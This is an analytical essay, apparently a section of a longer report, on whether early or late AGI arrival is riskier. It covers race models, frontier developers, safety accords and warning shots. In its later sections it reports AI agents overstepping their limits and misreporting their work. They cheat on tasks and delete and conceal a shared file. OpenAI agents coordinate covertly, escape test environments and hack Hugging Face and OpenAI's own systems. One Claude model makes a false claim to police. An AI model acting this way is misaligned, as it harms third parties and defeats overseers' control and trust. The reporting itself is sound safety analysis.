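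He had made a similar remark a year earlier, in a clip that people shared widely in early 2025. The clip probably comes from an interview with the psychologist Adam Grant on the 6 January episode of the podcast *Re:Thinking*, which Dyos (2025) covered for Fortune. This attribution is based on the clip's wording and date.

These statements count against the 2023 claim indirectly, but they don't refute it. The claim compared an early AGI with a late one, so takeoff in 2028 could be faster than Altman once expected and still be slower than takeoff in 2045. However, he attributes the faster takeoff to AI that improves AI research. The 2023 argument relied on scarce chips to slow takeoff, and better software makes scarce chips less of an obstacle.

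Part of the claim has held up. Computing power has kept growing quickly, so a later AGI would have more of it to use, and if AGI requires only one more idea, a long wait for that idea could end in a very sudden takeoff. But companies have installed so many chips since 2023 that an early AGI would have plenty of computing power too, and companies still have some room to increase spending. If AGI arrives in the next two or three years, the most likely reason is that AI has become very good at improving AI.

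With the invented risks used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's argument, an early AGI is safer overall only if its chance of a slow takeoff is more than 14 percentage points higher than a late AGI's. In the software example, an early AGI's chance is about 30 points lower, so the risk is 37% for an early AGI and 22% for a late one.

Those exact figures mean little, but neither the data on chips nor the history of other technologies supports a 14-point advantage for an early date. The compute overhang is not a good reason for someone who learns that AGI is coming soon to lower their estimate of risk. They probably have some reason to raise it, since an early AGI is evidence that software can improve quickly without new chips.

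## How many developers there would be, and which

In its 2023 case for an early AGI, OpenAI also claimed that developers would coordinate more easily on a short timeline. Defenders of this claim pointed out that only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all of them Western, and that most of them supported safety research. Training also took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. If AGI took much longer, other companies would catch up, employees would leave to found new ones, and Chinese developers would reach the frontier. The newcomers might be less careful.

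More developers could raise the risk in several ways. A company with a close rival loses more by stopping to test a model. An agreement to slow down needs more signatories, and one refusal can undo it. More organisations also have the chance to make a fatal mistake. But these effects would make an early AGI safer only if it arrived while there were still few developers.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

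*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) developed the standard model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

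Safety can change a score by at most 1, so a large μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains enmity as how a firm compares a disaster with another firm's victory. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity would be lower if the winner had promised to share its profits, because losing would hurt less.

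Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. The cut also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain, ε*es*/μ, equals the cost, ε/*n*. That gives *s* = μ/(*en*), so

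risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take no risks at all. The risk is 33% with three teams, 50% with four and 75% with eight. Going from two teams to three therefore adds 33 percentage points, while going from eight to nine adds less than three.

The results change if teams know more. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with enmity at 0.5.

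| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except in the middle row when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Capable teams are then confident enough of winning to take full precautions, and only weak teams skimp on them. A disaster therefore requires a weak winner, and a weak team can win only if every other team is weak too. At μ = 5, the chance that every team is weak is 9% with two teams and 8% with five. The winner is also less reckless with five teams, because the best of five weak teams is usually not very weak.

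In the bottom row, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and so an 80% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 removes the risk. More teams increase the risk here because they make it more likely that the top two are close, so a fifth team far behind them makes no difference.

In this model, knowing more about rivals is never safer than knowing nothing, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But they also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it harder to debate the risks in public. Today's developers know roughly how good their rivals' released models are, because outsiders test them quickly,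 but they know less about unreleased ones.

Enmity raises the risk in every version. If two teams each know only their own capability and μ is 2, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 19% to 33%. A race between hostile governments may therefore be more dangerous than one between the same number of companies whose staff used to work together.

An experiment with human players gives the model some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The players had far less at stake than a real developer does, but the result suggests that a company's caution can depend on its position in the race as well as its principles.

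### Racing through takeoff

In Armstrong's model, the race ends when someone wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Gan (2026) drops both assumptions in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, companies compete throughout takeoff, which here runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

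Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Moving faster improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, but part of the added danger falls on its rivals. So it accepts another month's delay only if that month removes a large amount of danger:

hurdle = *N* × 0.25% + (*N* − 1) × 7.5% × π

*N* is the number of companies, and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain. As *N* rises, the first term grows because each company counts a smaller fraction of the danger it creates, and the second grows because each company has more rivals to beat. The hurdle is 5.0% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. It would be 0.25% if the companies chose one pace together. These percentages measure accumulated hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.

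| Developers | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at that pace. The levels of risk are therefore assumptions. The comparisons are more useful, although they also depend on invented inputs. Removing one of the three companies lowers the risk by 22 points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. One company slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than the common rule does.

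The main version assumes that, at a given pace, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, adding companies can make each one slow down. Total risk still rose with every company that Gan added, from one to five.

Neither model includes the date when AGI arrives. Early arrival is safer in these models only if it changes a factor they include, such as the number of competitors, the gap between them, their hostility or their ability to agree on a pace.

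### The frontier in late 2026

In 2023 the leading language models came from a few companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far behind. SemiAnalysis compared models on a combined score in which the best result of each era would be 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wasn't OpenAI's best model. No open-weight model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In December 2024 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

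The number of developers now at the frontier depends on how close to the best a company must be to count. By May 2026, OpenAI had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index, at 159. Google, Anthropic and Meta were within five points of it, which makes four developers. A ten-point cutoff adds at least three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, for a total of at least seven. The margins of error for the top three companies overlapped, so the race at the front was already tight.

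Several companies released strong new models in the autumn:

- Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reports that on 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.
- Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), the company did not release the weights.
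- Mistral, based in Paris, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as TNW reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).
- Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that it passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

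Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary widely. Epoch AI once put the average lag at three months, and its figure for the period since January 2026 is four months. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says the lag has always been between 6 and 18 months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The lag was smallest in January 2025, around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model.

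The difference between public and private tests probably means that public scores overstate the abilities of open models. Developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune their models for well-known benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an example in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a new software test that CAISI wrote. Rankings can also change quickly. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at cyberattack tasks than GLM-5.2, which in June had been the strongest open-weight model at those tasks.

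All these comparisons use released models. If a leading company keeps a stronger model to itself, its real lead is longer.

The lag matters most if takeoff is fast. In Gan's 18-month race, a developer four months behind could still compete. If takeoff lasted only three months, that developer would start after the leader had finished. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before also suggests that a four-month lag is now a larger gap in ability than it used to be. So even with many capable developers, there could be only one or two that matter at the decisive moment.

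The 2023 description of the frontier is out of date, but part of it is still true. The leaders are still American companies under one government, and they're close to each other in capability. Most of the newer developers are a few months to a year behind them.

### What a longer wait would do to the number

Reaching any given level of AI capability takes less computing power as time passes. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as many, and it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4. It scored within two points of GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier and took roughly 11 times as much computing power to train, according to a speculative estimate.

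Some of that saving comes from copying. Researchers publish methods, anyone can study the design of an open-weight model, and a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). A follower doesn't have to pay for all the leader's failed experiments. Copying can bring many companies close to the frontier, but a company that only copies won't get ahead of it.

New money also adds competitors. Amazon has the cash and data centres to try again if Ergo disappoints. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that open models' long-run position depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue from AI pays for the next round of investment. On that view, a trailing developer with talented researchers but few customers may eventually drop out.

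The growing cost of the largest training runs, by contrast, tends to reduce the number of developers. If a leading run cost $1 billion today (an invented figure), growth of 3.5 times a year would bring it to $43 billion in three years. Very few companies could pay that, and some might merge or give up. But once the largest runs stop getting more expensive, cheaper training could let others catch up again.

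Chip controls limit the number of Chinese developers but not American ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Such controls should work better over three years than over twenty, because a longer period gives China more time to build its own chip industry.

The number of frontier developers might fall over the next few years and then rise. If so, and if only the number of developers mattered, the safest date for AGI would be in between, when there are fewest. The number also depends on what AGI requires. If it requires the largest training run anyone can afford, few developers will be able to build it at any date. If it requires an algorithm that runs on modest hardware, such as the brain-like one Byrnes expects, hundreds of developers could have the means to build it by 2045.

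A long wait also gives governments more time to license developers, merge them into one international project or nationalise them. If governments delayed AGI until 2045, it might come from a single closely watched organisation, but if a technical obstacle caused the delay, it might come from one of many competing developers.

It is much easier to predict who the developers would be if advanced AI arrives in 2028. The competitors will probably be today's leaders, with several Chinese and open-weight developers behind them. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, the first few extra teams add most of the risk. If four companies are already close together at the front, much of the supposed safety advantage of an early arrival is already gone.

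### Whether today's leaders are more cautious

Who the developers are could matter even if their number stayed the same. Some people in 2023 thought it lucky that the dominant companies respected safety as much as they did. Others thought the companies talked about safety mainly to reassure their staff.

The best recent comparison of their models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

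| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. The makers of the open-weight models near the bottom included Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This fits the claim that today's leaders would build a safer AGI than their likely successors. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) but far too small to explain a gap between 1% and 50%. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

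But rates also vary widely between models from the same company. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A developer near the bottom of the table might do as well as today's leaders in a year or two. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which checks whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent.

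Even the leading developers' models cheat on some tests. Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated, in 7.8 to 14.1% of runs (*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is good news, but it doesn't show how a far more capable model would behave when the stakes were high.

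A model's behaviour is also only indirect evidence of its developer's caution. Companies have commercial reasons to stop agents from cheating, since customers want the job done. They may have much less reason to delay a powerful model for six months while a rival catches up. And some newcomers have taken precautions that made their models less capable. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (TNW, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The score was still far above the previous model's 33%, so the precaution reduced the danger only slightly.

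Whatever the developer intends, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its safeguards. The developer also can't withdraw the model if a fault appears later, whereas it could at least switch off a closed model for everyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI from one of today's leaders carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and one from any other developer carries 30%. If today's leaders have a 90% chance of building an early AGI and a 50% chance of building a late one, the early date lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. This advantage depends on the leaders staying as careful as they are now, and the race experiment suggests that they might not if somebody overtook them.

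### Attempts to agree

In Gan's model, an agreement that binds every developer lowers the risk far more than removing a competitor does. Whether early AGI makes coordination easier could therefore matter more than the number of developers. The leading companies and both main governments all discussed limits in the autumn of 2026, which is some evidence that it does.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies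 develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. More safety work would still reduce the risk, although companies would partly offset this by developing AI faster. When Gan made every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk fell from 75% to 54%. It was about 4% if they also agreed on a pace.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further than the accord. TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is much closer to Gan's common rule than the accord is, because it would restrict capability directly.

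A rule like this needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture well. That would be unfortunate, since heavy reinforcement learning is the part of training Hubinger fears most.

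The exchange supports OpenAI's 2023 claim to some extent. Two leading rivals were publicly discussing how to slow down, and one replied to the other within a week. Thirty companies in a dozen countries would find that conversation harder. But the two rivals have not yet reached an agreement, and their discussion began when their own leaders thought very powerful AI was close.

International agreements are weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It can't serve as a common rule because the United States, China, Google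 and Meta did not sign, which leaves out both leading governments and two of the four companies that led Epoch AI's index in the spring.

After a summit in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". These phrases don't specify what companies may not build.

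Short timelines both help and hinder these efforts. If AGI arrives in 2028, negotiators need to persuade only a few companies, and the United States could bind the leading ones with a single law. But they would have about two years to agree on a measure, build a way to verify it and win China's trust. With twenty years, they might have to persuade many more developers, some of them hard to find, but they would have time for several failed attempts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, so the benefit of extra time depends largely on whether they spend it building trust or competing.

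China's late entry was another reason to hurry in the 2023 argument. That reason makes most sense when comparing advanced AI arriving in 2028 with its arriving in 2050. Over a shorter period, the American companies are a more immediate competitive threat to one another than the leading Chinese companies are, because the Chinese companies are further behind.

### Power in few hands

The race models leave out a risk of having few developers. If one company builds superintelligence well before anyone else and manages to control it, its leaders might gain more power than any government has ever had. They wouldn't need soldiers, officials or workers who could refuse an order, because AI systems could do those jobs. A government that took over the company would be in the same position. Several comparable developers could help check one another, and none could easily impose its will on everyone.

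Some people who discussed OpenAI's argument in 2023 preferred a single winner anyway. They feared that many competing AI systems could not agree to leave dangerous technologies alone, and that those willing to sacrifice everything else for power would gradually outcompete the rest. A single controlled superintelligence could prevent both outcomes. Their argument relies heavily on the winner being competent and decent.

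A permanent dictatorship by a few people with obedient AI would not count as AI catastrophe in the sense used here, because humanity would survive and humans, though very few of them, would still be in control. It would become one if the rulers later lost control of their AI, or used it to kill everyone else and then died out themselves. McAleese's broader category, existential risk, would probably include such a dictatorship either way.

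Whether early or late AGI is more dangerous can depend on how catastrophe is defined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early AGI built by a few companies carries a 20% risk of AI catastrophe and a further 10% risk of permanent tyranny, while a late AGI built by many companies carries risks of 25% and 3%. The early AGI is safer under the narrow definition, which excludes tyranny (20% against 25%), but more dangerous under the wide definition, which includes it (30% against 28%).

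## Visible AI failures before AGI and what they change

Companies and governments might accept strict limits on AI more readily after a warning shot, a visible AI failure short of catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses a narrower definition, "a non-existential public display of misalignment", which excludes ordinary software bugs and human misuse. Early writers on AI safety, including Bostrom, mostly expected things to seem fine until a misaligned AI was strong enough to win. The post argues that this now looks less likely, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven. A system can be good enough at hacking to do damage but too weak at other things to get away with it.

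A warning shot lowers the risk of catastrophe only if an AI system fails, people outside the company that built it find out, they blame AI, somebody responds in a way that deals with the cause, and the response takes effect before AGI arrives. This sequence can be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely. AGI's arrival date mainly affects the first and last steps.

### The window between visible harm and AGI

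The time available for warnings depends on the gap between the first AI able to do visible harm and AGI, so a long timeline doesn't guarantee more of it. If AI first became that capable in 2044 and AGI followed in 2045, people would get one year of possible warnings after a long wait. If the two dates were 2026 and 2030, they would get four years.

A simple model shows how much the gap matters. Let serious visible failures happen at random, λ times a year on average, during a window of *W* years. The chance of at least one is

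P(at least one failure) = 1 − e^(−λ*W*)

At a rate of 0.5 a year, or one every two years, the chance is 39% in a one-year window and 86% in a four-year window. But a response takes time to work. If it takes *d* years, a failure helps only if it happens at least *d* years before AGI, so

P(useful response) = 1 − e^(−λ(*W* − *d*))

or zero if the window is no longer than *d*. With a response that takes 18 months, the chance is zero for the one-year window and 71% for the four-year window.

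| Window before AGI | At least one failure | Useful if the response takes 6 months | Useful if it takes 18 months | Useful if it takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 63% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| 4 years | 86% | 83% | 71% | 39% |
| 8 years | 98% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

These figures hold only if every failure leads to a good response. If people find out about 80% of failures, blame AI for 70% of those, and then deal with the cause a quarter of the time, only 14% of failures lead to a good response. The rate of such failures falls from 0.5 to 0.07 a year, and the chance that at least one happens early enough in a four-year window to leave 18 months for the response falls from 71% to 16%.

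If a good response would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%, a four-year window would lower a forecaster's estimate by about 7 percentage points in the optimistic version and less than 2 in the other, while a one-year window wouldn't lower it at all. These inputs are made up, but they show that warning shots can matter hardly at all or about as much as several years of McAleese's alignment research.

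The model also treats each failure as an independent chance to prompt a response. But a government that ignored one failure would probably ignore another of the same size, so a longer window helps less than the table suggests. A very strong response, such as the ban Kokotajlo imagines after an accident, could also lengthen the window by delaying AGI.

Moving fast now would lengthen the window between the first visible harm and AGI, as some people hope, if it brought that harm forward by two years and AGI forward by only one. For that to happen, progress would have to slow down later, perhaps because developers ran short of chips. If all AI progress went twice as fast, a four-year window would shrink to two, and the chance of a useful response within 18 months would drop from 71% to 22%. A participant in the 2023 debate over OpenAI's argument made the related point that slowing progress just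 before the dangerous stage is worth much more than slowing it earlier.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which made it clear that AI can do visible harm. If AGI grows out of today's systems, a later arrival now means a longer window between visible failures and AGI. If AGI comes from a very different design, such as the brain-like one Byrnes expects, the window for that design might be only a few months. By then, years of trouble with language models might have made governments more careful, or people might dismiss those problems as belonging to an older technology.

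### Whether people would act on a warning

The best-known case for pessimism is Nate Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 Soares, of MIRI, had urged people in effective altruism to press governments on biological risks, as practice for AI. A pandemic had just killed huge numbers of people and cost trillions of dollars. An obvious test was whether campaigners could get a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more infectious or more deadly to study them. Governments often fund this research, and few people have much to gain from it. By contrast, AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to press ahead, and the danger from AI is more abstract. Soares argued that if governments couldn't agree to stop gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they wouldn't manage the much harder case of AI.

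By autumn 2022 there was no such ban, and Soares thought campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". President Biden's main spending bill also no longer included a planned $30 billion for pandemic preparedness.

People who replied to Soares objected that the pandemic was only one case, and that a large, disorderly government can fail at something easy while succeeding at something hard. The United States responded strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments also prepared for the Y2K computer bug, tracked dangerous asteroids, and secured Soviet nuclear weapons through the American Nunn-Lugar programme without waiting for a disaster. One commenter thought governments were more likely to act when a danger could hurt the decision-makers, the harm was sudden, and somebody had a workable policy ready. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it surprisingly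 easy to influence.

Defenders of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these. They quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, who said that nuclear weapons don't make money, while AI makes more money as it gets stronger, up to a danger threshold that nobody can see in advance. This is probably the main reason to expect a weaker response to AI than to past dangers, because every year without a catastrophe gives more companies and governments something to lose from limits on AI.

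Soares had some sympathy for one hopeful argument, which depends on when AGI arrives. In 2021 the people warning governments about these risks were mostly young and not well known. If AGI came twenty years later, some of them would be senior officials and trusted advisers. A commenter with policy experience added that activists normally allow six to ten years for a major law, citing an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, the power to negotiate drug prices. At that pace, a campaign that began in 2026 would succeed too late for AGI in 2028 but not for AGI in 2045. So even someone who thinks Soares is too gloomy about governments may expect warnings to help mainly if timelines are long.

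People can also misread a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event influences only people who have already worked out what it would mean. Its author took ChatGPT's release as a warning after years of thinking about the implications of such a system, and adds that earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that a model would have to subvert security measures in a way that made sense only if it was misaligned and trying to escape. The post adds that this could come too late, because a model able to do it might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way.

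A frightening and impressive display of power by an AI could even increase the danger, because governments and investors might conclude that AI matters more than they had thought and spend more on building it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are the best test so far of these arguments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that begins two months before the break-in. On 12 May, during a training run, an AI agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the later trouble didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

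On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which incidentally wiped their message board. It then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

The agents were working on a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. They looked for answers elsewhere, and on 10 July they found leaked login details for Hugging Face. On 11 July they ran their own code on its servers, and by the next day they had far-reaching control of several groups of servers.

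Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible, and the agents were now attacking its own research network too. A security alert went off on 19 July, the day the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. According to California's legal complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face says the agents got into five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data.

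OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but it had already missed a smaller warning. The agents' behaviour in May and early July was a clear sign of trouble. The company repaired the damage without understanding why it had happened, and a week after the first repair, the agents were inside another company's systems.

Other disclosures came at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner,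 which left the test environment connected to the internet. Gravestein's *The great misalignment* dates similar reports to 6 August for Meta and 7 August for Moonshot.

That makes four developers in under three weeks. The news about OpenAI probably led the others to check their records and made it easier to speak up, since it's unlikely that they all had their first such failure that summer. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were working through an enormous backlog of incidents, most of them presumably minor.

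A rate of 0.5 failures a year is therefore too low for failures of this size. At five a year, even a one-year window would have a 99% chance of at least one. If every failure led to a good response, but the response took 18 months, the chance of a useful warning would be zero for a one-year window and 92% for a two-year window. When failures are this common, there would still be plenty of warnings before an early AGI, but people may not have time to act on them.

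### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a milder set of failures. Its Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a fee or an access code, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

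IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a local police department about a homicide, falsely claiming to recall seeing someone in the area who matched a description. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little real-world harm and were much less serious than those it had reported in July and September. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

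IANS reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. If so, the federal government responded to a fairly harmless set of incidents within about a day, while its response to the much worse break-in at Hugging Face took months to become public. The difference may be that the October incidents involved the government's own websites, which would fit the commenter's claim that governments act faster when a danger affects the people in charge. But officials had also had a summer of incidents to consider by then, which could also explain the speed.

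### What people blamed

Almost everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong in July, but they disagreed about what. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated to complete a task people gave it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the same facts as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend. Huo (2026) reports, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that California's attorney general stresses OpenAI's conduct and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security.

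These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Developers need to isolate their tests more securely if the problem was weak security, and change how they train models if it was the model's goals.

OpenAI found evidence for both. It had run the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later ran the same kind of test with its normal ChatGPT setup, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and the training had rewarded this cheating.

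The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to call this a misunderstanding of the task. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others read the message board, decided that the hacking was unethical and refused to join. A similar failure by a system with no readable reasoning would be much easier to dismiss as a technical fault. An early AGI might be safer in one way, because its predecessors would leave better evidence of what went wrong.

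Improving test environments is the easier remedy, and a company can do it within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that this won't be enough as models improve, that developers must fix the training itself, and that nobody knows how. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers also doubt better security alone would prevent a repeat. If they are right, a short timeline leaves time to improve test environments but may not leave time to fix training, which matters more.

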